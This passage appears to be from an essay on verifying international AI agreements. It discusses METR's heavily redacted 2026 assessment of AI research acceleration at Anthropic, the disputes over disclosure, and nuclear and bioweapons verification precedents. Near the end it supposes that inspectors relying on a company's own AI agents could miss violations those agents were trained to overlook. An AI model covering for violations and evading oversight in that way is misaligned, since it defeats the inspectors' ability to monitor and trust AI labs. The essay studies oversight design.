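This problem arose in November 2026, although no treaty was involved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent August 12 to October 29 studying internal data at Anthropic to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included its highest-level conclusions about risk in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

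Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Outsiders could examine only a composite of benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Under other assumptions that mostly fit the data about equally well, that figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The lower end is close to no acceleration, so a skeptical reader could not confirm METR's conclusion from the public evidence.

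METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These disclosures told readers more than a verdict alone would, while revealing little secret information, and an arbiter in an AI agreement could do the same by naming the kinds of evidence behind a ruling. Releasing everything might still not have settled the disagreement, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

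The assessment also shows that a yes-or-no answer can hide how close the truth is to a threshold. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the company might plausibly have passed that mark. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

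A verdict-only inspector would have had to report 1.97 as "compliant" under a limit of two. The parties could reduce this problem by also permitting the answer "too close to call". With three possible answers, each report would carry at most 1.6 bits.

### How people received the assessment

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the redacted report's conclusion because it was no surprise and matched what the leading companies were already saying. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and suggested that Congress subpoena the redacted material. A reader who already believed the conclusion had little need for the missing evidence, so this reaction only weakly supports the idea that sealed findings persuade people.

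Others had doubted METR before it published. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed giving outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) answered in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, that some of them had close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. METR had itself disclosed those ties. None of this shows that METR's findings were wrong. But when readers cannot see the evidence, they have to judge the evaluator instead, and social ties that would hardly matter in a report with open data become a reason for doubt.

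METR's earlier work gives some evidence of independence. In March, METR (2026) examined all five redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage and published its opinion of the company's label for each. It thought most of the labels appropriate but proposed a more accurate one for a redaction that Anthropic had attributed to public safety. In May, METR (2026) wrote that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it criticized the sample size and questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited.

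Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, was not satisfied with the redacted report and asked Anthropic for the full version on November 27. The company refused on December 4. Its head for the UK and Ireland, Pip White, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work hard for others to verify (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

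Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that can keep it secret. This is close to Carnegie and Carson's solution. But a committee of politicians would then know the secret, and the public would have to trust the committee as it now has to trust METR.

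This case is easier than an alarm under a treaty because Anthropic agreed with the finding and the only dispute was about how much to disclose. When the United States accused Russia over the 9M729 missile, Russia rejected the finding itself. An inspected party that can redact the evidence against it would have every reason to do it, so an AI agreement should let the arbiter control redactions.

### Who should decide whether a state complied

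Supporters of sealed verdicts argue that the parties should settle their doubts about the inspector in advance. If both sides have examined its code, tested it on each other's cases and agreed on its error rates, neither can reasonably complain about the method when it loses. Courts and referees also depend on the parties accepting the procedure before they know whom it will favor.

The history of nuclear testing offers some support. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. American experts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from their seismic waves, using a method calibrated in Nevada. Many seismologists thought the estimates were too high, because the rock under the main Soviet test site transmits the waves more strongly than the rock in Nevada. In 1988 each country let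 the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. These experiments helped the two governments agree on how to verify the limit, and in 1990 the US Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none.

But the scientists in 1988 were calibrating a measurement, whereas an inspector that judges code could pass every joint test and still misjudge a new kind of program. Vetting also reassures only those who took part in it. Daley warns that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance, and providing it would expose more secrets. Panda and James McKeon likewise conclude that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. A senator who dislikes the agreement could argue that a "compliant" verdict is no better proven than a "breach" verdict.

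Whole-Lab Inspection, published by AI Frontiers, proposes giving up much of the secrecy. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could question employees, examine the hardware and read the logs that companies already keep of experiments, messages and often employees' screens. This access would let them enforce rules that are hard to write as a computation, such as limits on how long AI agents may work unsupervised or on which skills a company may train into a finished model.

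The case for a verdict-only inspector depends on how many secrets it would protect. The plan assumes that a determined state can already steal most of them, by hacking or by bribing staff, so open inspection would expose little more. If that is true, a verdict-only inspector protects very little and makes accusations much harder to prove. But stealing secrets piece by piece takes time and may fail, while an inspector with read-only access to a company's code could learn a great deal in the first week. The inspecting state would keep that knowledge even if the agreement collapsed a month later. Inspectors would also learn where a data center is vulnerable to sabotage, and the plan mentions sabotage as a way to slow a country that refuses to cooperate.

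Human inspectors would not end arguments about evidence either. They would work for the rival government, so the accused could call them spies or say they had misunderstood what they saw. They would also need help, because no team can read everything a large company writes. If they relied on the company's own AI agents, they could miss violations that the company had trained those agents to overlook.

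Others would let AI help with inspections but never decide whether a state complied. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* takes this position on President Trump's September 2025 proposal to the UN for an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons. It argues that states are unlikely to accept "black box" judgments and that the system should only produce leads for human analysts. A state would learn of the concern and the reasoning behind it, and would have time to reply in writing. If questions remained, the parties would turn to the consultations already provided for in the convention.

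This would have spared many of MiDAS's victims if someone had read their replies. But it doesn't settle what the human who decides may see when the data is secret. An official who sees only the word "breach" can do little except approve the verdict. If officials read the records, the secrets are exposed, as they would be under Whole-Lab Inspection. A mixed panel that reads only a few disputed records would be a compromise.

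The biological weapons proposal also has a fairness problem. In 2025, 113 states submitted annual reports under the convention, but 74 of them kept their reports from the public. A system that learned only from public data would have reports from 39 states and would find more apparent anomalies in the countries that disclose the most. Similarly, an AI inspector might raise more alarms against the state that keeps fuller logs. Comparing the two sides' alarm counts would then be misleading, and a state could reduce its alarms by recording less, unless the agreement specified which records to keep.

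An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends starting with a voluntary one-year trial that uses only information collected outside a country's laboratories. The organizers would count how many questions the system prompted and how many of those states resolved, and would ask participants whether the process was fair. Rival states could test an AI inspector in a similar way, for instance by agreeing that no verdict in the first year would carry a penalty. Each side would then see how the other handles an alarm while neither has much to lose by admitting a mistake.
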